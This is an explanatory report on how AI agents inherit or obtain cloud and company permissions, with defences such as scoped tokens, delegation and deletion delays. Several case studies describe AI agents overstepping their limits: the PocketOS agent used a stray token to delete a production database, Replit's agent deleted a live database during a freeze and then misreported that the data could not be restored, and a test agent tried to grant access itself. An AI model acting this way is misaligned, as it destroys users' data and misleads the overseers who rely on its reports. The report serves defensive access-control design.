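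Other limitations also call for caution in applying these data to AWS. The data cover applications such as customer databases, and permissions on cloud infrastructure may follow a different pattern. Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already invest in managing access, and both sponsors sell products that address the problem they measured. Most importantly, the study observed only people. Oso argues that agents behave differently, but it labels its example of an agent reading every reachable record within seconds "illustrative" and provides no measurements to support its claim that agents continuously test what they can do.

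However, the argument only requires that an agent occasionally choose an unusual permission, and the *ToolPrivBench* tests showed that some models turn to more powerful tools when ordinary ones return errors. Agents also take more actions as companies adopt them. Jacobs reports that Amazon's management wanted 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. Even if an agent made no more mistakes per action than an engineer, more actions under the same broad roles would produce more accidents.

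Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Its argument is a good reason to narrow the role for everybody, though it doesn't establish that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence. A role can be too broad for years without causing problems until something uses the extra permissions. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon later said of a different incident, in its retail business, that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. That explanation fits the Cost Explorer outage better than "user error" does.

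### Which control would have stopped the deletion

If the employees' account is right and Kiro deleted the environment using the engineer's role, any one of four controls could have prevented the deletion. The controls have different drawbacks and can fail in different ways.

If the engineer's role had not included permission to delete the production environment, neither the engineer nor Kiro could have deleted it. By Amazon's own account, the role was broader than intended, so this restriction should have been in place. The drawback is that an engineer who has to delete and rebuild something, perhaps at night during an emergency, must first find somebody who can grant permission. Oso observes that organisations grant broad access to avoid blocking work.

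Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. That is probably true of most unused access, but a 90-day record does not show which permissions are needed once a year to recover from a disaster. And if an engineer's normal duties include deletion, the role must allow it, so an agent that inherits the role can delete too.

The engineer can keep a broad role if Kiro has a separate identity with a narrower one. The Kiro team now does this with an agent that investigates the team's production alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the agent, which has read-only access to AWS accounts. In one case, it produced a written diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and an engineer then decided what to do. An agent with read-only access could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment.

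A read-only agent could not have made the engineers' intended changes either. The read-only design suits an agent that investigates, and 96.9% of this agent's tool calls only read data. If an agent is supposed to repair things, somebody has to decide which changes it may make and maintain a second set of permissions.

In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro would have met that principle in December 2025, because it had the same access as the engineer. A separate identity therefore helps only if the company gives it fewer permissions than the person has.

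**An explicit ban on deletion** overrides any permission in AWS's permission system, and a company can apply it to all ordinary roles in an account. It works even if somebody has given a role overly broad permissions, which Amazon says happened here. Of the four controls, it is the most dependable against this particular accident, provided that it covers the operation Kiro used.

Meeting that condition takes some work. An environment consists of many resources, and an agent can destroy it by removing a database, terminating machines or replacing the configuration with an empty one. Leong's agents did something similar on a small scale when they deleted a protected folder by deleting its parent. A total ban on deletion would also be expensive, since developers often delete and recreate test environments, and abandoned ones cost money. The company would have to limit the ban to production,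 label production resources correctly, and keep a separate procedure for the rare justified deletion.

AWS now sells help with such rules. Its Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, turns written guidelines into fixed rules and uses mathematical logic to verify that agents cannot break them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Greenlight enforces the rules outside the agent's runtime environment (inside-it.ch, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*). KBY Technologies points out that "deterministic" describes how the service enforces a rule and does not guarantee that the rule is right. A proof that Kiro obeys its rules would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage if none of those rules covered production environments.

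A colleague asked to approve the change would very likely have objected on seeing the words "delete and recreate" next to the name of a live service. A human reviewer can also catch harmful actions that nobody thought to prohibit. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither engineers nor AI should have that much access to production without peer review.

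Requiring human approval takes up the approver's time and makes the agent wait. Wheatley reports that many users think constant human approval defeats the purpose of automation. Amazon accepted similar delays in its retail business in March 2026, when it began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Senior engineers are few, and they may start to approve routine requests without reading them. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it.

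Banning the agent from deleting production resources and giving it its own identity with fewer permissions would probably have added the least to AWS's daily work. Engineers would have kept their own access, and approvers would have had to review only the exceptions. Peer review, the only specific safeguard Amazon announced besides training, depends on someone paying attention every time.

### The survey behind 17% and 76%

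Articles in favour of narrow permissions often cite the statistic that 17% of organisations that limit their AI systems to the necessary permissions have had incidents, compared with 76% of those that grant too many. NHI Mgmt Group attributes these figures to a "2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey" and concludes that companies that fail to limit AI access properly are 4.5 times more likely to have a security incident.

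The source is a survey commissioned by Teleport, which sells identity and access software for infrastructure. According to Teleport's press release (2026), Eleven Market Research surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025, at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. The respondents were in the United States (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*).

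In *2026 Research*, published on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) reports responses to the question "Do AI systems often have more access than humans?" Of the respondents, 51% answered "Yes, slightly" and 19% "Yes, significantly". Pitts explains that the comparison is with a human in the same role. A confirmed AI-related incident was reported by 35%, and another 24% only suspected one, for a total of 59%.

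Neither the press release nor the blog post explains which answers made an organisation "over-privileged" or "least-privileged", but the published figures allow a guess. If *w* is the share of over-privileged organisations, the two incident rates must average out to the total:

0.76*w* + 0.17(1 − *w*) = 0.59

The solution is about 71%, close to the 70% who answered yes, so Teleport probably put everyone who said yes in one group and everyone else in the other. In that case, the "least-privileged" group includes organisations whose AI merely has no more access than a person. A company whose coding agent inherits an engineer's entire role would belong to that group, so AWS's arrangement with Kiro would have counted as least privilege.

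The smaller group would contain about 60 organisations, of which about ten had a confirmed or suspected incident. A gap of 59 percentage points is too large to be chance even with so few, but its cause is harder to establish. The same person judged the AI's access and reported the incidents at the same time, and somebody who has just investigated an incident is more likely to know that the AI had too much access, or to describe it that way afterwards. An organisation that uses agents heavily will also tend both to grant more access and to have more incidents, whatever its permissions. Finally, the survey counted autonomous agents, chat tools and compliance automation all as AI in infrastructure, so the two groups may have been using quite different systems.

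Pitts also reports that Teleport found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest. Pitts suggests that the confident organisations have deployed more complex agents without securing them. The same explanation could account for much of the gap between broad and narrow access, but Pitts writes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". To support that claim, Teleport would have to compare similar agents doing similar work, with and without narrowed permissions, and count the incidents over the same period.

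## A credential broader than its purpose: the PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

Kiro apparently used a role that its engineer had chosen. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, used a credential that nobody had given it. The credential belonged to the company's account with Railway, the cloud provider that hosted its database.

### From a staging task to an empty database

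Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion. According to Crane, the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a service's data.

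To do so, the agent needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` operation with a volume's identifier. Deleting that volume removed the production database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Reports give different dates for the incident. Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so the date was 24 April.

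On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment service, was still billing newer customers whose accounts didn't exist in the restored database.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Earlier reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, still describe the data as lost. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours were the time he had waited for a definite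 answer about recovery.

### Where the founder and Railway disagree

Railway confirms the main facts. In a Railway blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script. The two accounts differ on which tokens Crane could have used and what happened to the backups.

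Crane writes that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available and that this one was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. Railway is right that customers can limit a token by environment. Abdelwahab explains that they can tie a project token to one environment, and an August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already lists project tokens alongside the broader types. However, Railway describes no API token that permits only some operations, so Crane is right on that point.

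Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane had concluded that they were gone. Abdelwahab says that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the user interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. In either case, PocketOS could not restore its recent data without Railway's help.

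### Why no token fitted the job

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service, but the token did not record that purpose. Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent* describe the four types of credentials that customers can use today, and Abdelwahab's post lists the same four.

| Credential | Where it works | What its holder can do there |
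|---|---|---|
| Account token | All the user's workspaces and projects | Anything the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace | No limit on operations described |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No limit on operations described |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | What the granted role permits, such as viewer or member |

Railway's three types of API token narrow the resources in a scope but not the operations. Suppose the domains and the database belonged to the same production environment E. The job then required the permissions

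N = D × {add, remove},

where D is the set of domains. As far as the documentation shows, the narrowest API token that covered the job permitted

T = R(E) × O,

where R(E) is the set of all resources in the environment and O the set of all operations that the API offers on them. T includes everything in N, but it also includes deleting the production volume.

A project token for production would therefore have allowed the same deletion, but it would have protected the company's other projects. A project token for staging would have blocked the deletion but could not have managed production domains. Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" is correct only if the domains and the database were in different environments or projects.

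The fourth type, OAuth, is a protocol that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password or key. Railway (2026) introduced it for outside applications in January, three months before the incident. Its scopes correspond to Railway's user roles, so a viewer scope comes close to read-only access. But a user who wants an application to change domains has to grant it a role that also includes other permissions. Railway's later guidance for agents also mentions "a few capability scopes" but does not explain what they cover.

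A company may be able to limit an agent's token by creating an extra user with few permissions and issuing the token from that account. In the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked about read-only tokens and was told that a token should inherit its user's access to the workspace. Railway says in its security guide that users with the Editor role cannot take destructive actions such as deleting services or projects, but the guide does not mention volumes. The method also fails with workspace tokens. Railway's *Access groups* explains that such a token represents the workspace itself, so it can reach every project even when the company has restricted its members to a few.

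Developers also have practical reasons to choose a broad token. In another forum thread, *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a workspace owner's script for creating test environments failed, and the accepted answer was to use an account token. Developers have an immediate reason to widen access when a script fails, but no error message alerts them to excess access.

Other providers also limit the operations a token can perform. Cloudflare (2026) offers a permission that lets a token end users' sessions but not change the organisation's other settings. GitLab's *Customer Feedback* describes tokens, still being tested, that combine read and write permissions for particular resource types and projects. An equivalent Railway token for Crane's job would have allowed only changes to domains in one project.

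Such tokens take more work to build and use, because the provider has to assign every operation to a permission and developers have to choose from a longer list. Railway describes users of the manual process creating a token and hoping "they didn't mess up the permissions". Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) reduces this work by offering ready-made sets, such as "Read-Only", with a summary of what each token can do. Such a summary would have addressed Crane's complaint that nothing warned him about deletion when he created the token.

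### The rules the agent had been given

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which the press called a confession. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model generated it after the deletion. The record of the API call is more reliable.

The reply does quote one of the agent's rules, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command. A careful engineer would infer that someone who forbids irreversible changes to code doesn't want the database deleted either. The model would have had to make the same inference while trying to solve another problem.

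PocketOS could have written a broader rule, but Railway would not have enforced that either. Its API checked only that the token was valid and covered the volume, and the token passed both checks. The agent also wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. That guess would have been correct if the agent had used a project token for the staging environment.

Crane notes that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production environments. Nobody has publicly explained why the guardrails did not stop this command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane concludes that vendors must enforce such limits in gateways, tokens and the services themselves.

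### Replit's code freeze

An earlier deletion shows the same weakness in written rules. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

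The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still change the database. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered it manually, which is another reason to be cautious about what agents report after an accident.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on one would no longer have access to the other. He said it had also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking changes to their code, which would give them an actual freeze.

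Railway already separated PocketOS's staging environment from production, but an account token works in both, so separate databases would not have been enough to prevent the deletion. The separation restricts an agent only if every credential the agent can reach is limited to one environment.

### Preventing a deletion and undoing it

Railway's main change was to delay deletion. Customers could already restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it in the dashboard. Railway explained in a reply to sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the PocketOS call used an operation without this grace period. Programs that called the API therefore had less protection than people who used the dashboard. Railway now applies the same delay to deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab says it also delays deleting the backups.

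The delay does not prevent an agent from requesting a deletion, and the customer may still lose the service until somebody restores the volume. But nobody has to decide in advance which deletions are mistakes, and deployment scripts can still delete volumes without waiting for a person. Each deleted volume takes up storage for two more days. For PocketOS, the delay would probably have reduced the loss of three months of bookings to a short interruption, since Crane noticed the deletion within minutes.

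The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before many companies return to work. The agent's credential must also not let the agent shorten the delay or destroy the remaining copy.

The protection has a gap even for volumes. In May 2026, a customer accidentally replaced a database volume and asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The customer was told that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours through an emailed link, but that there was "no path forward" if the volume had been wiped, which means emptied instead of deleted. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Before the PocketOS incident, another customer had raised this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny).

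For this reason, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents. A company can store them with another provider, under a credential that its agent doesn't have. An agent with a valid database password can also empty a table without deleting the volume, so a delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect against this. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced a trial of point-in-time recovery for MySQL, which can undo such changes by restoring a database to an earlier moment. No backup can undo an agent's disclosure of customer data or a password.

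Crane wanted Railway to prevent deletions by requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would hardly meet that requirement, because an agent that can find the volume's identifier can probably find its name too. Confirmation by text message would be harder to bypass, and so would confirmation by email if the agent has no access to the mailbox. Either would also interrupt scripts that delete volumes for legitimate reasons.

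Railway does require users to approve destructive changes prepared by its own assistant, Railway Agent. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer believed that the assistant had destroyed a database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both volume changes as "Discarded", so the deletion had never taken effect. If the bot was right, the review step prevented a serious loss, since the customer had no backup.

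Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which lets agents manage projects without a token file on the user's disk. The user approves the connection in a browser and selects which workspaces and projects the agent can access. Railway states that access tokens from such grants expire within an hour. An old copy in a forgotten file would therefore be useless, although a client may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens.

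Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through the server because the server's tools are predefined. A fixed list of tools prevents arbitrary API requests, but an agent can still misuse a tool on the list. The server also cannot restrict an agent that can run `curl` with a token from elsewhere, as the one at PocketOS did. Crane points out that Railway was already promoting the server the day before the deletion.

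Railway has made less progress on the tokens themselves. Abdelwahab promised to reconsider how the site presents them, so that users can see how much access each one gives. But when a customer later wanted a read-only token for an agent, the accepted answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had none. The reply suggested the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before changing production, though PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

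### Was PocketOS at fault?

Some readers blamed the customer. One participant in the forum thread about backups wrote that others "should be fine" if they didn't keep a production key in a random file. A commenter at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume.

The first criticism is partly justified. Railway told users in its documentation not to share account tokens, and its security guide now includes advice to keep tokens in a secret store and never in the code repository. If PocketOS had stored the token that way, or had restricted which files the agent could read, the agent would probably not have found it. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, which made every other mistake more harmful.

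The second criticism assumes that Crane knew what he was granting. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab largely accepts this, writing that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

Secrecy is also an unreliable safeguard, even for experts. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that an attacker stole a credential from Railway's own build servers in October 2026, and that an internal system accepted it for purposes Railway had not intended. Leaving a token in a readable file makes misuse more likely, but the token's scope determines how much damage the misuse can do. If the PocketOS token had covered only domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion even though the agent found the token in a readable file.

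Developers often cannot keep credentials away from a coding agent without making it less useful. Railway advises agents that work in a user's terminal to use its command-line tool, and logging in with that tool stores a session on the user's machine. An agent that follows this advice has access to a working credential even if the developer has removed every forgotten token.

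## Company assistants that act for many users

The agent at PocketOS was working for one developer when it found the token, but an assistant that serves a whole company may act for a clerk and, a minute later, for a manager. The services behind it must therefore be able to identify whose request they are handling. The assistant can use a single account for everybody, impersonate the person who is asking, or work by delegation, where each request identifies both the person and the assistant.

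### Shared accounts, impersonation and delegation

If the invoice assistant has a shared service account, it logs in to the payments service under that account for every user. Managers release payments through the assistant, so the account must have permission to release them. The payments service cannot distinguish a clerk's request from a manager's, so only the assistant's program can stop a clerk from releasing a payment. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

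Such an account can cause trouble even without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala argues that if the agent had used a shared administrator account, the grant would have looked legitimate, and the log would have named the service account but not the person who wanted access.

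With impersonation, the assistant passes on the user's own access token, and the payments service treats the request as if the user had sent it. A clerk, who has no permission to release payments, therefore cannot release them through the assistant either. Impersonation is easy to build and resembles the arrangement AWS employees described for Kiro. However, MCP forbids passing tokens on, which rules out the simplest version for assistants that use MCP servers.

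In May 2026, the business software company Red Hat published a design for delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives only part of the user's permissions. Red Hat objected to impersonation because an attacker who takes over the agent gets everything the user's token allows, and because the log shows all actions under one identity when the agent calls other agents.

### Permission from both the user and the agent

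In Red Hat's design, an action goes ahead only if both the user and the agent may perform it. If U is the set of the user's permissions and A the set of the agent's, the agent acting for that user has the permissions

U ∩ A,

meaning those that appear in both sets. Suppose the company with the invoice assistant has chosen these permissions for the clerk (C), the manager (M) and the assistant (A):

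C = {read invoices, draft payments, export suppliers}

M = {read invoices, draft payments, release payments, export suppliers, change bank details}

A = {read invoices, draft payments, release payments}

The assistant can then do the following for each of them:

C ∩ A = {read invoices, draft payments}

M ∩ A = {read invoices, draft payments, release payments}

The other two designs give different results with the same people and assistant. In this comparison, the shared account has exactly the permissions in A, although real shared accounts often have more.

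| Design | What the assistant can do for the clerk | What it can do for the manager | Identity that the payments service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Read, draft, release | Read, draft, release | The assistant |
| Impersonation | Read, draft, export suppliers | Read, draft, release, export suppliers, change bank details | The clerk or the manager |
| Delegation | Read, draft | Read, draft, release | The assistant and the person |

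Only the shared account breaks the company's rule that clerks may not release payments. Impersonation follows the rule but gives the assistant permissions it doesn't need. Under impersonation, but not delegation, hidden instructions in an invoice could make the assistant export the supplier table during a clerk's session or change a supplier's bank details during a manager's session.

Delegation does not prevent the assistant from wrongly releasing a payment during a manager's session, because both the manager and the assistant have permission to release payments. The company could remove this permission from the assistant. Managers would then have to release payments themselves in the payments system, which may add little work if they do so in one batch a day.

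Red Hat demonstrated the rule with three users, four agents and five documents. Bob belongs to the Finance and Admin departments and can open three of the documents himself, one of which is public. Through an agent that covers Finance and Engineering, he can open only two, because the agent has no access to the Admin document. An agent that covers every department still cannot open the HR document for Bob, because he has no HR permission. The demonstration sets permissions by whole department. The same calculation applies to an invoice assistant, which needs finer permissions that separate reading from changing.

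The rule also applies when one agent calls another. Alice, who belongs to Engineering and Finance, asks the agent `summarizer-tech` for a summary, and that agent asks `reviewer-ops` for a second opinion. Together they have

{Engineering, Finance} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} ∩ {Engineering, Admin} = {Engineering}.

The reviewing agent therefore cannot open a Finance report to check the summary against it. But if the first agent copies figures from that report into its message, the reviewing agent receives them. The intersection limits which documents an agent can fetch, but not what other agents send it. Zhou and Zhang treat sharing a draft with a reviewing agent as a separate decision that needs its own authorisation.

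Red Hat put the check in a policy engine outside the agents, which carry no tokens and have no information about permissions. Injected text therefore cannot change the result. A team can also deploy the same agent separately for HR and for the technical departments by changing only the policy. The infrastructure must then attach the right user to every request, because the agent cannot detect a wrong one.

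### A request that carries both identities

OAuth, the protocol that Railway uses for outside applications, has an extension called Token Exchange (RFC 8693) that can produce a token with two identities. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to draft a payment for invoice 4417. The clerk has signed in, so the assistant's infrastructure has a token that identifies the clerk. It sends this token and a credential that identifies the assistant to the company's authorisation server, and requests a token for the payments service.

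The authorisation server verifies both credentials and checks whether this assistant may act for this clerk. If so, it issues a short-lived token with contents such as these:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "scope": "payments:draft"
}
```

The field `sub` names the person the request is made for, and `act` names the program making it. The payments service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and `aud`, which identifies the service the token is meant for. It then checks that both the clerk and the assistant have the "draft payments" permission. Both do, so it creates the draft and logs both names. If the assistant tries to release the payment with the same token, the service rejects the request, because neither the token's scope nor the clerk's permissions cover a release.

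The service has to use both names. If it checks only the clerk's permissions and ignores the scope, the assistant gets the same access as it would by impersonating the clerk, although the log is better. Token Exchange carries the identities, but as Vuppala points out, the organisation has to decide what a user may delegate, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

Red Hat's example tokens reverse the standard's fields, putting the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, so a service that follows the standard would mistake the agent for the user. Under the standard, services must also treat earlier agents in a chain as information only and ignore them when deciding on access. Red Hat's policy engine instead calculates the intersection of permissions across the whole chain. To get this result from ordinary services, a company would have to narrow the scope each time it exchanges a token.

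A scope such as `payments:draft` still covers every invoice and every amount. Another extension of OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request narrower permission with structured data, for example the operation "draft", invoice 4417 and a maximum of 1,200 euros. The authorisation server can put the same data into the token, and the payments service can check the call against it. The payments service has to support these fields, and somebody has to define them for every kind of operation.

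Vuppala illustrates such a request with an imaginary employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. After she confirms what the agent will submit, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. Emily then says the owner is out and asks the agent to just give her access. The agent tries, but the application refuses because the agent's connection can only check access. A separate service has the credential for changing access and acts only on a recorded approval, so the eagerness Vuppala saw in his test would do no harm here.

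For risky requests, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot give itself, such as a passkey or a biometric check.

### Restrictions lost on the way to the service

An exact permission helps only if it reaches the service that performs the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, it does not, because the credential carries only a general permission to send mail. If s is the summary, the policy P allows a single effect:

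Allowed(P) = {(send, s, Alice)}.

The mail service, which receives only the general permission, allows

E(M(P)) = {(send, x, r) : x is any message, r is any recipient}.

This fails Zhou and Zhang's condition that the possible effects stay within those the policy allows, because the possible effects include sending the summary to Bob and sending a customer list to Alice, neither of which the policy allows. Checking the credential again would not help, because it no longer contains the recipient or the content.

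If the mail service can check the missing details, the company can fix this by providing them, for instance with a Rich Authorization Request. If it cannot, a gateway can withhold the mail credential and forward only a message that contains s and goes to Alice.

A program can check the condition automatically if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of what each tool does must be in a restricted formal language, such as Datalog. The translation of a call's effects into the policy's terms must include every resource and recipient the call might reach. Nothing may bypass the checks. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because if "Alice" is a mailing list that includes Bob, the translation has to include him.

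Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" for this purpose, which state what data a tool may read, who it may send the data to and what it may change. The contracts would need maintenance, because a tool could start forwarding its data to an outside service without a change to its name or arguments, which would make the old contract false.

Red Hat's design has the same weak point. Red Hat calls the connection to databases and storage services the "last mile" problem, because each of these systems authenticates callers in its own way. Suppose a gateway receives a token that names both the clerk and the assistant, and then logs in to a database with the password of one general account. The database is again being accessed through a shared account, so the gateway must enforce every restriction, and the database log will show neither the clerk nor the assistant.

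### The agent's own permissions

If a company gives its assistant every permission, the intersection rule allows the same access as impersonation. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance deals mainly with the agent's own permissions. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. Roles should match small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of teams or the organisation chart. Reading and writing should be separate roles, and actions such as deletion should need additional approval.

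Microsoft also recommends keeping the agent's permanent role minimal and granting further permissions only for the duration of a specific workflow. The invoice assistant could normally be limited to reading and drafting, and receive permission to release payments when a manager starts the daily payment run. Hidden text in an invoice could then still cause a release during the run, but not when the manager opens the invoice at another time.

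Agents' roles tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its task seems to require only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more access than the agent needs and moves on. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can combine their data in ways nobody approved, and someone reviewing one role at a time would miss this.

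Like Red Hat, Microsoft wants logs to identify the agent and the user it acts for, but it adds "if applicable" because some agents work without a user. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any agent request without a user behind it. An invoice assistant that sorts mail overnight could not work under that rule unless the company made an exception or ran the job on behalf of an employee who is not working at the time. Microsoft's approach allows the overnight job, but only the agent's own permissions limit it, so they have to be especially narrow.

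Microsoft also says that every service should check roles and scope again on each call rather than rely on the program that coordinates the agent. These are recommendations, and neither company has published data on how often its approach prevented harm or blocked useful work.

### How common each design is

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked IT and security professionals how their organisations identify AI agents. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Baron (2026) reports the results in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*.

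| How the agent identifies itself | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| The identity of an application or workload | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| An identity of its own | 36% |
| The identity of a human user | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The 43% corresponds to shared accounts and the 31% to impersonation. No answer corresponds to delegation, which requires both the agent's identity and the user's. The survey did not establish whether agents with their own identity also pass on the user's. A workload identity may work much like a shared account if the services behind it don't receive the identity of the user who made the request.

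Respondents were also asked how their organisations usually determine an agent's access. The most common answer was predefined rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%) and the agent's own permissions (18%). "Both the person's and the agent's" was not an available answer, so the share of companies that apply the intersection rule remains unknown.

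In the report's detailed results, 32% of organisations can distinguish what agents do from what people do "very clearly". The summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, but that group includes any that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

These figures come from 228 online responses. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and nothing indicates that this one was random. The survey is good enough to show that shared accounts and borrowed identities are common, but not to rank the designs exactly.

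It also suggests one reason shared accounts persist. Using an existing shared account takes a developer almost no work, but about half of the respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering work. Of all respondents, 7% said more than ten days, and a third did not know.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

The most prominent failure of an assistant with many users in 2026 involved members of the public. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, describes an AI-assisted tool that helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link, but the system did not properly verify that the address they gave belonged to the account. Attackers named other people's accounts, gave their own addresses and received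 the links. They could then log in to any account that did not have two-factor authentication.

According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI*, Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people, and said it began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The number of stolen accounts may be lower because, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains, the count may include people who used the tool to reset their own passwords. Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks and said it would fix the check before relaunching the tool.

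Meta and the press describe the cause differently. Krebs on Security (2026) reported instructions on Telegram for tricking the AI support assistant, which would "happily" add an email address to an existing account. Meta writes in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. The letter doesn't explain which steps the model decided and which ordinary software handled, so readers can't tell from it whether the attackers tricked the model. It does document a permission failure, in which a system that could send a reset link for any account sent links to people who had no right to the accounts.

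The intersection rule could not have prevented this, because it works only when the company has already verified the user's identity. People who use account recovery cannot log in, so the system has no user permissions to combine with the tool's. The limit has to be on the request itself. In this case, the recovery service should have sent reset links only to an address already on the account. Then it would not have mattered what the attackers told the assistant.

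### What governments ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) is joint guidance from agencies in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and a registry that links these identities to approved roles. Systems should refuse any agent not in the registry. High-impact actions should require just-in-time credentials, and a central policy service should verify identity and authorisation for each request.

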